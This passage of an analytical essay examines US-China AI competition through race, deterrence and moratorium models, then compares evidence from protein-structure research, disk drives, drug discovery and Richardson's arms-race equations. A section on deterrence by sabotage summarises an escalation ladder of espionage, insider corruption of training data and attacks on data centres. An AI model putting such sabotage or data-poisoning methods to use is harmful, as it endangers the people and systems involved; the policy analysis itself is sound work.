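Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their best models. Free models attract users and developers around the world, and they let other people supply the computing power, which helps companies that are short of chips. Publishing also lets American rivals study and use the models, which looks like a mistake in a race for a single prize, but a follower's methods are less useful to the leader than the leader's would be to the follower. The practice may be changing as Chinese models improve. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max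 private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and China promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

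The draft could mean that Beijing thinks China now has technology worth keeping from its rival. It could equally be meant to gain leverage in negotiations or to stop Chinese companies from moving abroad. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. The exemptions don't fit well with the idea of a race, because they protect the most important channel through which Chinese AI reaches Americans.

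### General AI or adoption

A race model applies to a state only if the state wants the prize. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task. Many in Washington assume China also wants to build AGI.

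Some Chinese companies plainly aim to build AGI. Liang has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going beyond it to superintelligence. The Communist Party has also begun to discuss such systems. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), published in the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning is evidence that the party takes the possibility seriously, but not that it wants to build such systems first. A government with that fear might well prefer to slow down.

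The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, focuses on using the technology. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it covers industry, science, health and public services. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race narratives in 2018, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win a race to AGI or superintelligence.

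A country with too little computing power to train the largest models would concentrate on using smaller ones, whatever its leaders wanted. The American chip controls may therefore have produced some of the behavior that people cite as evidence that China isn't racing. But a chip shortage cannot explain why Chinese regulators discouraged imports that would have eased it, and this is the best reason to doubt that the Chinese state is in a hurry to build AGI.

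If China mainly wants AI adoption, the two states are competing for different things. Many countries can succeed at adoption, and it has no end point, so m is low and enmity probably is too. The United States could still cut corners because it believes China is racing, as happened with Soviet missiles. In that case, better information about China's aims would improve safety more than better information about its AI models.

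### Departments, companies and a scandal

The model treats each government as one player with one set of payoffs, but American decisions in 2026 came from several bodies with different aims. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted restricted chips to China. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that his department had wanted controls on Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department had delayed them.

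Days later, Commerce issued the rule on remote access, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Bessent then said that sales of older chips needed no further limits.

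Congress disagreed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), one would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

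No new information about China's abilities set this off. Legislators were already working on chip bills, and the scandal made it politically risky to oppose them. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China. That criticism would be fair if the United States were a single player, but it is several. Nvidia wants revenue, Commerce wants exports, the Treasury collects a fee, and members of Congress want to look tough on China, so each can act consistently while the country as a whole does not.

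Adding these interests explains the reversals, but a model with adjustable weights for security and commerce could fit a ban or a sale equally well. Nobody has measured those weights for chip policy before a decision, though data on lobbying or votes might make that possible.

Chinese policy is harder to observe, but companies and regulators there have also pursued different aims. Regulators were telling companies to buy fewer chips, yet Nvidia and AMD sought licences for 3.4 million, which they would hardly have done without Chinese customers.

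Race models predict that a leader will withhold chips from its rival, and five of the seven decisions in the table fit that prediction. Coin tosses would match at least five of the seven 23 percent of the time. The prediction was right until the summer of 2025. It was wrong about the later H20 and H200 decisions if the lead that matters is the few months between the two countries' models, and untested if it is the lead in computing power. The prediction that a leader takes fewer precautions when it sees a close rival is also untested. DeepSeek showed the United States that its rival was close, but the reductions in precautions that followed had other likely causes.

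## Sabotage threats and moratoriums: models in which states hold back

A government with a close rival can cut its own precautions or restrict the rival's chips. It can also threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project, or agree with the rival that neither will build the most dangerous systems. Some models predict that such threats or agreements will lead states to hold back, because a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would endanger everyone in it.

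### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state races to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to disable the project before it is finished. If the state loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. A state that expects sabotage should therefore not start. They call this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

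*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that attacks will escalate in steps. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers then quietly corrupt its training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state might openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Burying data centres would protect them from missiles but not from hackers, and construction could take three to five times as long.

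Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence by sabotage in words, but simple algebra shows what it requires. Let k be the probability that sabotage works, L the rival's loss if the first state's dash succeeds, and E the expected cost of retaliation. The rival should attack if kL > E. If the first state gains G from a successful dash and loses F if sabotage wrecks it, the threat deters it when kF > (1 − k)G. When G is ten times F, sabotage must work more than about 91 percent of the time. If a bigger prize raises both L and G, it gives the rival more reason to attack but also makes the dash more tempting.

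*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side must also be able to see the other's project. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states sabotage technologies they fear, but they are not examples of deterrence, since the danger of sabotage had not stopped the targets from starting. None of the targets could have retaliated with an arsenal like China's or America's. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

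In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity, especially if its leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if better security makes covert sabotage impossible, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

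### The trust dilemma

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue from these premises that a state close to building superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to attack it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds it.

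In Katzke and Futerman's example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and joint racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. In this stag hunt, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than 11 percent confident its rival will hold back too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could work. But the threshold is this low because joint restraint is worth 10, a value they chose as an illustration.

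They give another example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Racing is therefore the smaller risk. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something, such as an inspection agreement, lowers the chance that China will build it to below 10 percent. This comparison is more useful than the table of payoffs, because officials could at least try to estimate the two risks.

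Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they think a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough for satellites to see, and should be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The second claim looks doubtful in 2026, when companies train the most capable models for sale. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is being used to train a commercial product or a system that a treaty forbids. Closer inspection might reveal military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this risk is a main reason arms control is rare. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and add that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

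### When a pause pays

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state gains by pausing. Their model has two states and these variables:

- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- s is the probability that a racing state's system is safe, set at 0.85 on the basis of expert surveys. A pausing state's system is always safe.
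- Δ (delta) is the leader's head start, and σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the technology.
- P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For the leader it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).
- B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses.

If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is at least as good only when

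C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (1 − P) × (e^B − 1) − 1.

In a winner-take-all race between two equal states, W is 1 and P is 0.5. If σ is 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. When C is 5, each state expects 0.50 if both pause. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but victory is then worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 on average, so it expects 0.08. Pausing is therefore clearly better if the rival pauses. If the rival races, however, a state expects −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing. Each state should therefore do what it expects the other to do, as in a trust dilemma.

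The outcome changes if one state has a head start of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's performance.

| Stable outcome | C, equal states | C, one state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86 | None |
| Only the leader pauses | None | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A clear lead removes the need for trust, because the leader is either willing to pause whatever its rival does or unwilling to pause while its rival races. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Doubling this uncertainty (σ) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to 0.76 and 2.16.

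The word "pause" is misleading, though, because in this model it means developing superintelligence with every precaution. When both states pause, one of them still builds it and collects the full prize. A moratorium that delayed the benefits for years would sacrifice more, so C would have to be higher than these thresholds to justify it.

### Shared ruin that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. It is worth V to whoever deploys it first, works safely with probability π, costs I to deploy, and does damage D to each state if it fails. In a winner-take-all race, the two states expect:

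- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV > I, however large D is.

For example, if π is 0.8, I is 10, V is 40 and D is 200, the first state expects −18 and the second −40. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but letting the rival deploy is worse. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from a V of 12.5 to 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5, so a worse catastrophe makes self-destructive racing occur over a wider range of V.

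Fear can even speed up the race if a state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it thinks the rival's system would be safe only 70 percent of the time, coming second is worth −60 instead of −40. Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the original example, the first state would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together only if the second received at least 44 percent of the prize.

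### Whether restraint lowers the risk

The two models differ on whether holding back makes disaster less likely. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, because a pausing state builds a safe system if it wins. Tan's baseline model assumes that somebody will deploy the technology and that disaster is equally likely whoever does. In the example, both states would get 0 if they left the technology alone, but a state choosing between first and second place doesn't have that option. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which a state has to assume that its rival is accelerating.

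The moratorium model comes close to Tan's result with different numbers. If σ falls to 0.05, cutting corners nearly decides a race between equals, and a state whose rival is racing should pause only if C is above 53. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether one government can make the other more likely to hold back by doing so itself. The second state in Tan's model also cannot sabotage the first, which would give it an alternative to racing or waiting for ruin.

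Tan is less hopeful about inspection than Katzke and Futerman. Inspection can reassure a leader while its rival is years from finishing, but near the end of the race it may show a laggard that it is about to lose and provoke a rushed deployment.

### Summits and an incident channel

Governments have discussed AI risk repeatedly since 2023.

| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
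| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Officials exchanged views but announced no agreement |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | A group of governments that did not include China agreed to link their AI safety institutes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Both said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | China signed the joint declaration and the United States did not |
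| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Members created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | They agreed on further AI talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents |

The United States became less interested in global rules over this period. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. But its direct contact with China grew. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

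Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the next talks should cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report carried by ChinaTechNews. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

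None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. Governments in a trust dilemma would start with small steps like these to build confidence, but racing states would also want an incident channel, because it lowers the risk of an accidental war without slowing them down. The promise on nuclear weapons likewise required little of either side unless one had planned to let AI decide whether to use them. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators gave a less cooperative explanation for the talks, saying that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

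### What officials say about catastrophe

The moratorium model depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, President Biden's order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit.

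The official American record since then is less consistent. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity before the September 2026 summit. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). That statement fits a trust dilemma but, like the lab leaders' answers at Davos, doesn't commit him to any action.

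Chinese officials sound more worried than American officials. At the summit Xi said AI must develop under human control, and the warning in Qiushi about human survival went further. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. These statements suggest that Beijing perceives a higher cost than Washington does, but we cannot tell from them whether either government's C is nearer to 1 or to 10.

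### What an absence of sabotage would show

A lack of known attacks on AI projects is weak evidence about whether the threat of sabotage deters states. It could mean that the threat works, that no government has yet seen a rival bid for dominance, or that attacks have happened in secret. Secret attacks are plausible because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim could mistake sabotage for bad luck. Governments may also hold back from sabotage because they fear retaliation, in which case a rival's bid for dominance could go ahead.

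The behavior of US AI companies gives some reason to doubt that deterrence is already working. They openly aim at superintelligence, and their models improved faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their slowdowns to the need for safety and security work, not to a threat from China. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, since China may not see commercial development as a bid for dominance.

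We would learn more from a public confrontation. Suppose a government identified a rival's project as a bid for dominance and threatened to disable it. If the rival then stopped or accepted inspectors, and no accident or shortage of money explained the change, deterrence would be the best explanation. If the rival carried on and nobody attacked, the threat would have been empty. This test would not rule out earlier secret attacks. To detect those, researchers would need declassified records or a technical investigation that traced failed training runs to a foreign government.

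The prediction that sabotage threats deter a dash for dominance therefore remains untested. The prediction that states will agree to pause once they fear catastrophe enough is also untested, because nobody has measured that fear and no agreement has yet called for either power to stop. Tan's prediction that limited disasters will not slow a race between states has been right since the incidents of summer 2026, but a forecast of "no change" was equally accurate. If the model also applies to companies, as Tan suggests, it was wrong about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paused some training after those incidents.

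## Races for discovery: protein structures, patents and disk drives

Researchers have better data on races between scientists and between firms than on what governments fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured whether competition lowers the quality of research on proteins. This comes close to testing the central claim of AI race models, that rivals gain speed by taking less care. Economists had earlier tested how disk drive and drug makers respond to rivals, and their results fit the theory less well.

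### Who spends most in a patent race

AI race models descend from models of firms competing for a patent. In the simplest kind, which Glenn Loury published in 1979, a firm that spends more on research is more likely to make the discovery in any given month, but its earlier spending doesn't affect its chances. Economists call such a race memoryless. No firm can be ahead, so none has a reason to relax or give up.

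Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published a version in 1980 in which firms keep paying until one of them succeeds. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and loses 5 percent of its value each year. A firm that spends 2.5 a year has about a 10 percent chance of success that year, and doubling the chance takes four times the spending. A firm with no rivals would spend 2.5 a year. Two rivals would spend 5.3 each and three would spend 6.8 each, because a slow firm risks losing the prize. A single owner of two laboratories would spend only 1.5 on each.

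In Loury's own version, firms pay for all their research at the start. Each firm invests less as more rivals enter, but the discovery still comes sooner. Whether new rivals lead a firm to invest more or less therefore depends on when it pays for its research.

In the Harris and Vickers model that Zizzo tested in the laboratory, a race has several steps and firms can see who is ahead. For example, two firms might compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. A firm's chance of making the next breakthrough equals its share of the two firms' total spending on that breakthrough.

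| Breakthroughs so far | First firm spends | Second firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1–0 | 14 | 5 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 |

Spending is highest at 1–1 because the next breakthrough decides the winner. At 1–0, a breakthrough by the second firm would only draw it level, a position worth 25 after subtracting the cost of the final step. The second firm therefore spends little, and the leader can stay ahead without spending much.

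If luck plays no part, the follower may give up at once. Iain Cockburn compares this to a foot race between equal runners, one of whom starts 20 metres ahead and keeps looking back. The runner behind can never catch up, so has no reason to try. But Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found that if a firm's past research keeps its value, the follower may work harder to catch up under some conditions. In the laboratory, tied players did invest the most, but leaders did not pull away.

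### Adding quality to the race

These models explain how much firms spend but not how carefully they work. Hill and Stein's model adds the quality of the work. Two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither knows how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. Each extra month improves the result by less than the one before and gives the rival more time to publish first.

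Let g be the probability that a rival has started, and L the share of the credit that a scientist loses by coming second. The rival may have started up to Δ months earlier or later, and r is the monthly discount rate. It follows from Hill and Stein's assumptions that a scientist should publish once another month would improve quality by a proportion no greater than

r + gL / [Δ(2 − gL)].

Without a rival, g is zero and only impatience limits the work. To see how much the penalty for coming second matters, suppose r is 0.5 percent, Δ is 12 months, and every six months of work removes 63 percent of the remaining flaws. Hill and Stein (2025) report in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that structural biology teams that lose a race receive 21 percent fewer citations. The second row below uses that figure for L.

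| Situation | Months of work | Quality, as share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 21 | 97% |
| 70% chance of a rival, second place loses 21% | 16 | 93% |
| 70% chance of a rival, second place gets nothing | 9 | 77% |

The model makes three directional predictions. A scientist who is more likely to have a rival will work faster and less well. Scientists will invest more in starting promising projects, which will therefore attract more competition. As a result, scientists will do their most hurried and worst work on the most important problems.

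### Measuring haste in protein research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grew from seven structures in 1971 to nearly 150,000 by 2018.

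Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. University and company laboratories produced 16,215 of them. The archive let Hill and Stein measure each part of their model.

| Part of the model | Measure |
|---|---|
| Promise | How highly cited the structure should be after three years, predicted only from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein |
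| Competition | Whether another team had already deposited a near-identical structure when the winner's became public |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure |
| Quality | An index of how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many bond angles are implausible |

The quality scores are the most valuable part of these data. The archive calculates or checks them, so scientists cannot inflate them, and they do not depend on how interesting the protein is. The other measures are weaker. The prediction of promise explains about 18 percent of the variation in citations, and the measure of speed leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the slowest step.

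Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The less promising structures had about a 6 percent chance of being in a race, and the chance was 3.8 percentage points higher for the promising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, an 11 percent reduction in time, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

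### Haste or harder proteins

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to work on. When they adjusted for the size of each molecule, which predicts quality well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins are not the only cause.

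Their best evidence comes from 4,219 structures by structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19 percent of these structures led to a paper, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. The groups therefore had less reason to worry about being first. If important proteins are harder to work on, these groups' work on them should suffer too.

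| From the 10th to the 90th percentile of promise | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change in working time | 2.5 months less | About 2 months more |
| Change in quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the columns to competition, which would account for more than four months of working time and 0.4 standard deviations of quality. The true effect on quality could be larger, because the public groups may have raced a little too. But the comparison assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups, and the public groups mostly chose smaller, less studied proteins.

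A direct comparison is less favourable. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were not detectably worse than others. Hill and Stein reply that a scientist hurries because of the rivals she fears, who may never appear in the archive. To get around this, they used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to attract a race than other proteins. This comparison implied a loss in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. However, the method attributes the whole quality difference between human and other proteins of similar size to competition. Taken literally, it implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

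A survey experiment avoids the problem of harder proteins by changing only what scientists believe about their rivals. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random half that another team was probably doing the same work. That half expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they were alone. They also scored 3.4 percent lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences, competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

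The survey records what people expect to do, and only about one in ten of those invited answered, but it supports the direction of the main result. It also suggests that competition shortens a project much more than it reduces the number of checks, perhaps because scientists work longer hours or drop less important tasks first.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

Lower quality matters most to drug designers, who need to know where a molecule will fit. By one published standard, about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurred for drug design, though racing was not the only cause.

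Other scientists later recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing by solving the same protein structures again. A better version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and repeating the experiment, which costs roughly $120,000. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat, and estimated the total cost at $2.3 to $6.6 billion, compared with about $3 billion for the Human Genome Project.

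Scientists would have repeated some of this work even without a race, for example when better equipment became available, so the upper figure is probably too high. But neither figure includes the cost of delayed drugs.

Structural biologists once avoided the problem with an informal rule. A team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others not to compete with it to solve the structure. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by treating a scooped paper like any other. In the model, this lowers L and gives scientists more time.

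### Disk drives: the follower innovates more

Harris and Vickers expected the leader to invest more than its follower. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found the opposite in the computer disk drive industry, where firms trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern remained after he allowed for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among companies that made drives for their own use.

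Lerner's result agrees with another patent-race model, by Jennifer Reinganum, in which an established firm gains less from a new product because it replaces the firm's own sales. Mitsuru Igami later estimated the strength of this effect in the same industry, using data from 1981 to 1998. The effect explained at least 51 percent of established firms' lag behind new entrants in adopting new technology, even though the established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to move first.

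The disk-drive evidence counts against one race model and in favour of another. A modeller who chooses between them after seeing the data can explain either a fast leader or a fast follower. Lerner's result also does not show that followers are careless, since a firm can innovate more without testing less.

### Drug discovery: firms mostly ignored each other

Textbooks often use two drug companies as their example of a patent race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examined whether such companies match each other's spending. It used confidential records from ten large firms, five American and five European, which together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered more than 17 years and were broken down by research programme. Cockburn describes the work in a chapter of *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, edited by Sussex and Marchant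 (1999).

Cockburn compares a simple race to a gold rush. When someone finds gold, everyone hurries to the same place, and each nugget one miner finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research works this way, firms should raise their spending when rivals do and become less productive when rivals succeed.

Neither happened. Scientific breakthroughs might make every firm spend more at once, so Cockburn and Henderson controlled for them by tracking the most cited papers in the life sciences. They then found no reliable link between a firm's spending on a programme and its rivals' spending. The best predictor by far was the firm's own spending the year before, so assuming no change predicted spending better than the race model did.

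Firms also benefited from their rivals' success. A firm whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2 percent more productive. Cockburn and Henderson think firms learned from each other's discoveries. Patients also respond differently to similar drugs, so a firm that came second could still profit.

They do not claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour. Some race models predict that a follower will give up when its rival speeds up, which would weaken the link between their spending. The data also cover only drug discovery, and firms may race harder when they test and launch drugs. But the results are evidence against the simple prisoner's dilemma in which every firm must speed up whenever a rival does.

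### From proteins to AI

Hill and Stein say their result should apply in other fields where people agree on which projects are promising, coming second carries a real penalty, and more time produces better work. AI labs broadly agree on which abilities are valuable, but it is less certain that they meet the other two conditions.

A team whose rivals publish first loses about a fifth of its citations. The worked example suggests that an AI lab will hurry far more than a biologist would if it thinks second place is worth nothing. Winning can also help a firm in later rounds, since Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology, and that the winners do more follow-on innovation. But priority in science is permanent, whereas AI labs overtake each other every few weeks and the losers keep many of their customers. The penalty for releasing a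 model second may therefore be smaller than the labs imply when they talk publicly about a race.

Cutting corners is easier to hide in AI than in structural biology. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, so a biologist who rushes leaves a record that anyone can check. No comparable score exists for the safety of an AI model, and a lab that skips a precaution may never have to admit it. Competition should therefore lead to more corner-cutting in AI.

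The same fall in quality would also do much more harm in AI than in structural biology. A bad protein structure mainly wastes the time of the next person who uses it, and another team can replace it. A dangerous AI system could harm people who never chose to use it, and a better version might come too late to help them. Whether labs would also hurry more depends on how much of the damage falls on them, as the pauses of 2026 suggest.

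Labs can also reduce the effect by spending money rather than time on testing, through automation, while a biologist can't pay to make a crystal grow faster. If the survey of scientists is any guide, OpenAI may have given up less care than its cuts to testing time suggest. Labs can also correct many faults after a release, whereas a biologist usually has to start again. That limits the damage from rushing but makes an early release more tempting.

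Hill and Stein's method suggests a better test for AI than comparing whole companies. Researchers could check whether a lab tested its models that had close competitors less thoroughly than those that didn't, which would hold the lab's wealth and culture constant. The test would still need an independent quality score, and no frontier lab is as free from competition as the structural genomics groups were.

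Competition lowered quality in structural biology, as predicted. The comparison with the public groups makes this explanation more convincing than the alternative, that important proteins are just harder. The prediction that leaders outspend followers was wrong for disk drives, if innovation is a fair guide to spending, and the prediction that firms match their rivals' investment was wrong for drug discovery. The size of competition's effect on quality has not been tested for AI.

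## Arms races and the outbreak of war: how formal models did against data

Drug companies mostly ignored their rivals' research budgets, but governments have better reasons to watch a rival's spending on weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, began putting this idea into equations during the First World War. Researchers have since tested his model, and later models of why wars start, on far more data than anyone has for AI.

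### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms levels of two rival countries. Richardson assumed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival's arms.
- a and b measure fatigue, the drag on further growth from the burden of a country's own arms.
- g and h are grievances, which make a country arm whatever its rival has.

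The race settles at a stable level if ab > kl. Since k and l are multiplied together, one country can react strongly without causing a runaway race if the other reacts weakly enough.

Suppose each country starts with arms spending of 50, and that fatigue is 0.3 and grievance is 10 on both sides. If each reacts to its rival with a strength of 0.2, spending at first rises by 5 a year (10 from reaction, minus 15 from fatigue, plus 10 from grievance). The rise then slows, and spending levels off at 100. If the reaction strength is 0.4, spending at first rises by 15 a year and then ever faster.

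| Years | Reaction 0.2 | Reaction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 82 | 308 |
| 20 | 93 | 1,008 |

Adding a third country can also make spending grow without limit in a race that was stable. If each of three countries reacts with a strength of 0.2 to each of its two rivals, its total reaction is 0.4, and spending grows as in the last column. The 2013 AI model also predicts more danger with more competitors, but for a different reason.

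Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). Countries in his model do not work out their best choice, as players in a game do. If knowing a rival's past spending did not help predict a country's own spending, that would count against the model.

### Fitting the equations to military budgets

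Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as in a runaway race, and he took this as support. But spending could have grown the same way if arms manufacturers and generals had pushed up each country's budget regardless of the other side, or if both sides had been reacting to a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem, because different models predict the same data.

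Later researchers looked for year-to-year reactions. *Arms Race Modeling* examined the spending records of twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. It tested statistically whether one country's past spending helped predict the other's, after accounting for the other's own past spending. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. Annual records are short, so the test could have missed weak reactions, but strong ones should have shown up in more pairs.

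A country's military spending in one year is typically a very strong predictor of its spending the next, as it was for drug companies. This is compatible with Richardson's equations but is weak evidence for them, because, as Smith points out, other explanations lead to the same equation. If a country keeps 90 percent of last year's spending before any reaction or grievance, Richardson's model implies a fatigue of 0.1. The same figure could also mean that officials start from last year's budget and change little, or that the country is moving slowly towards a target.

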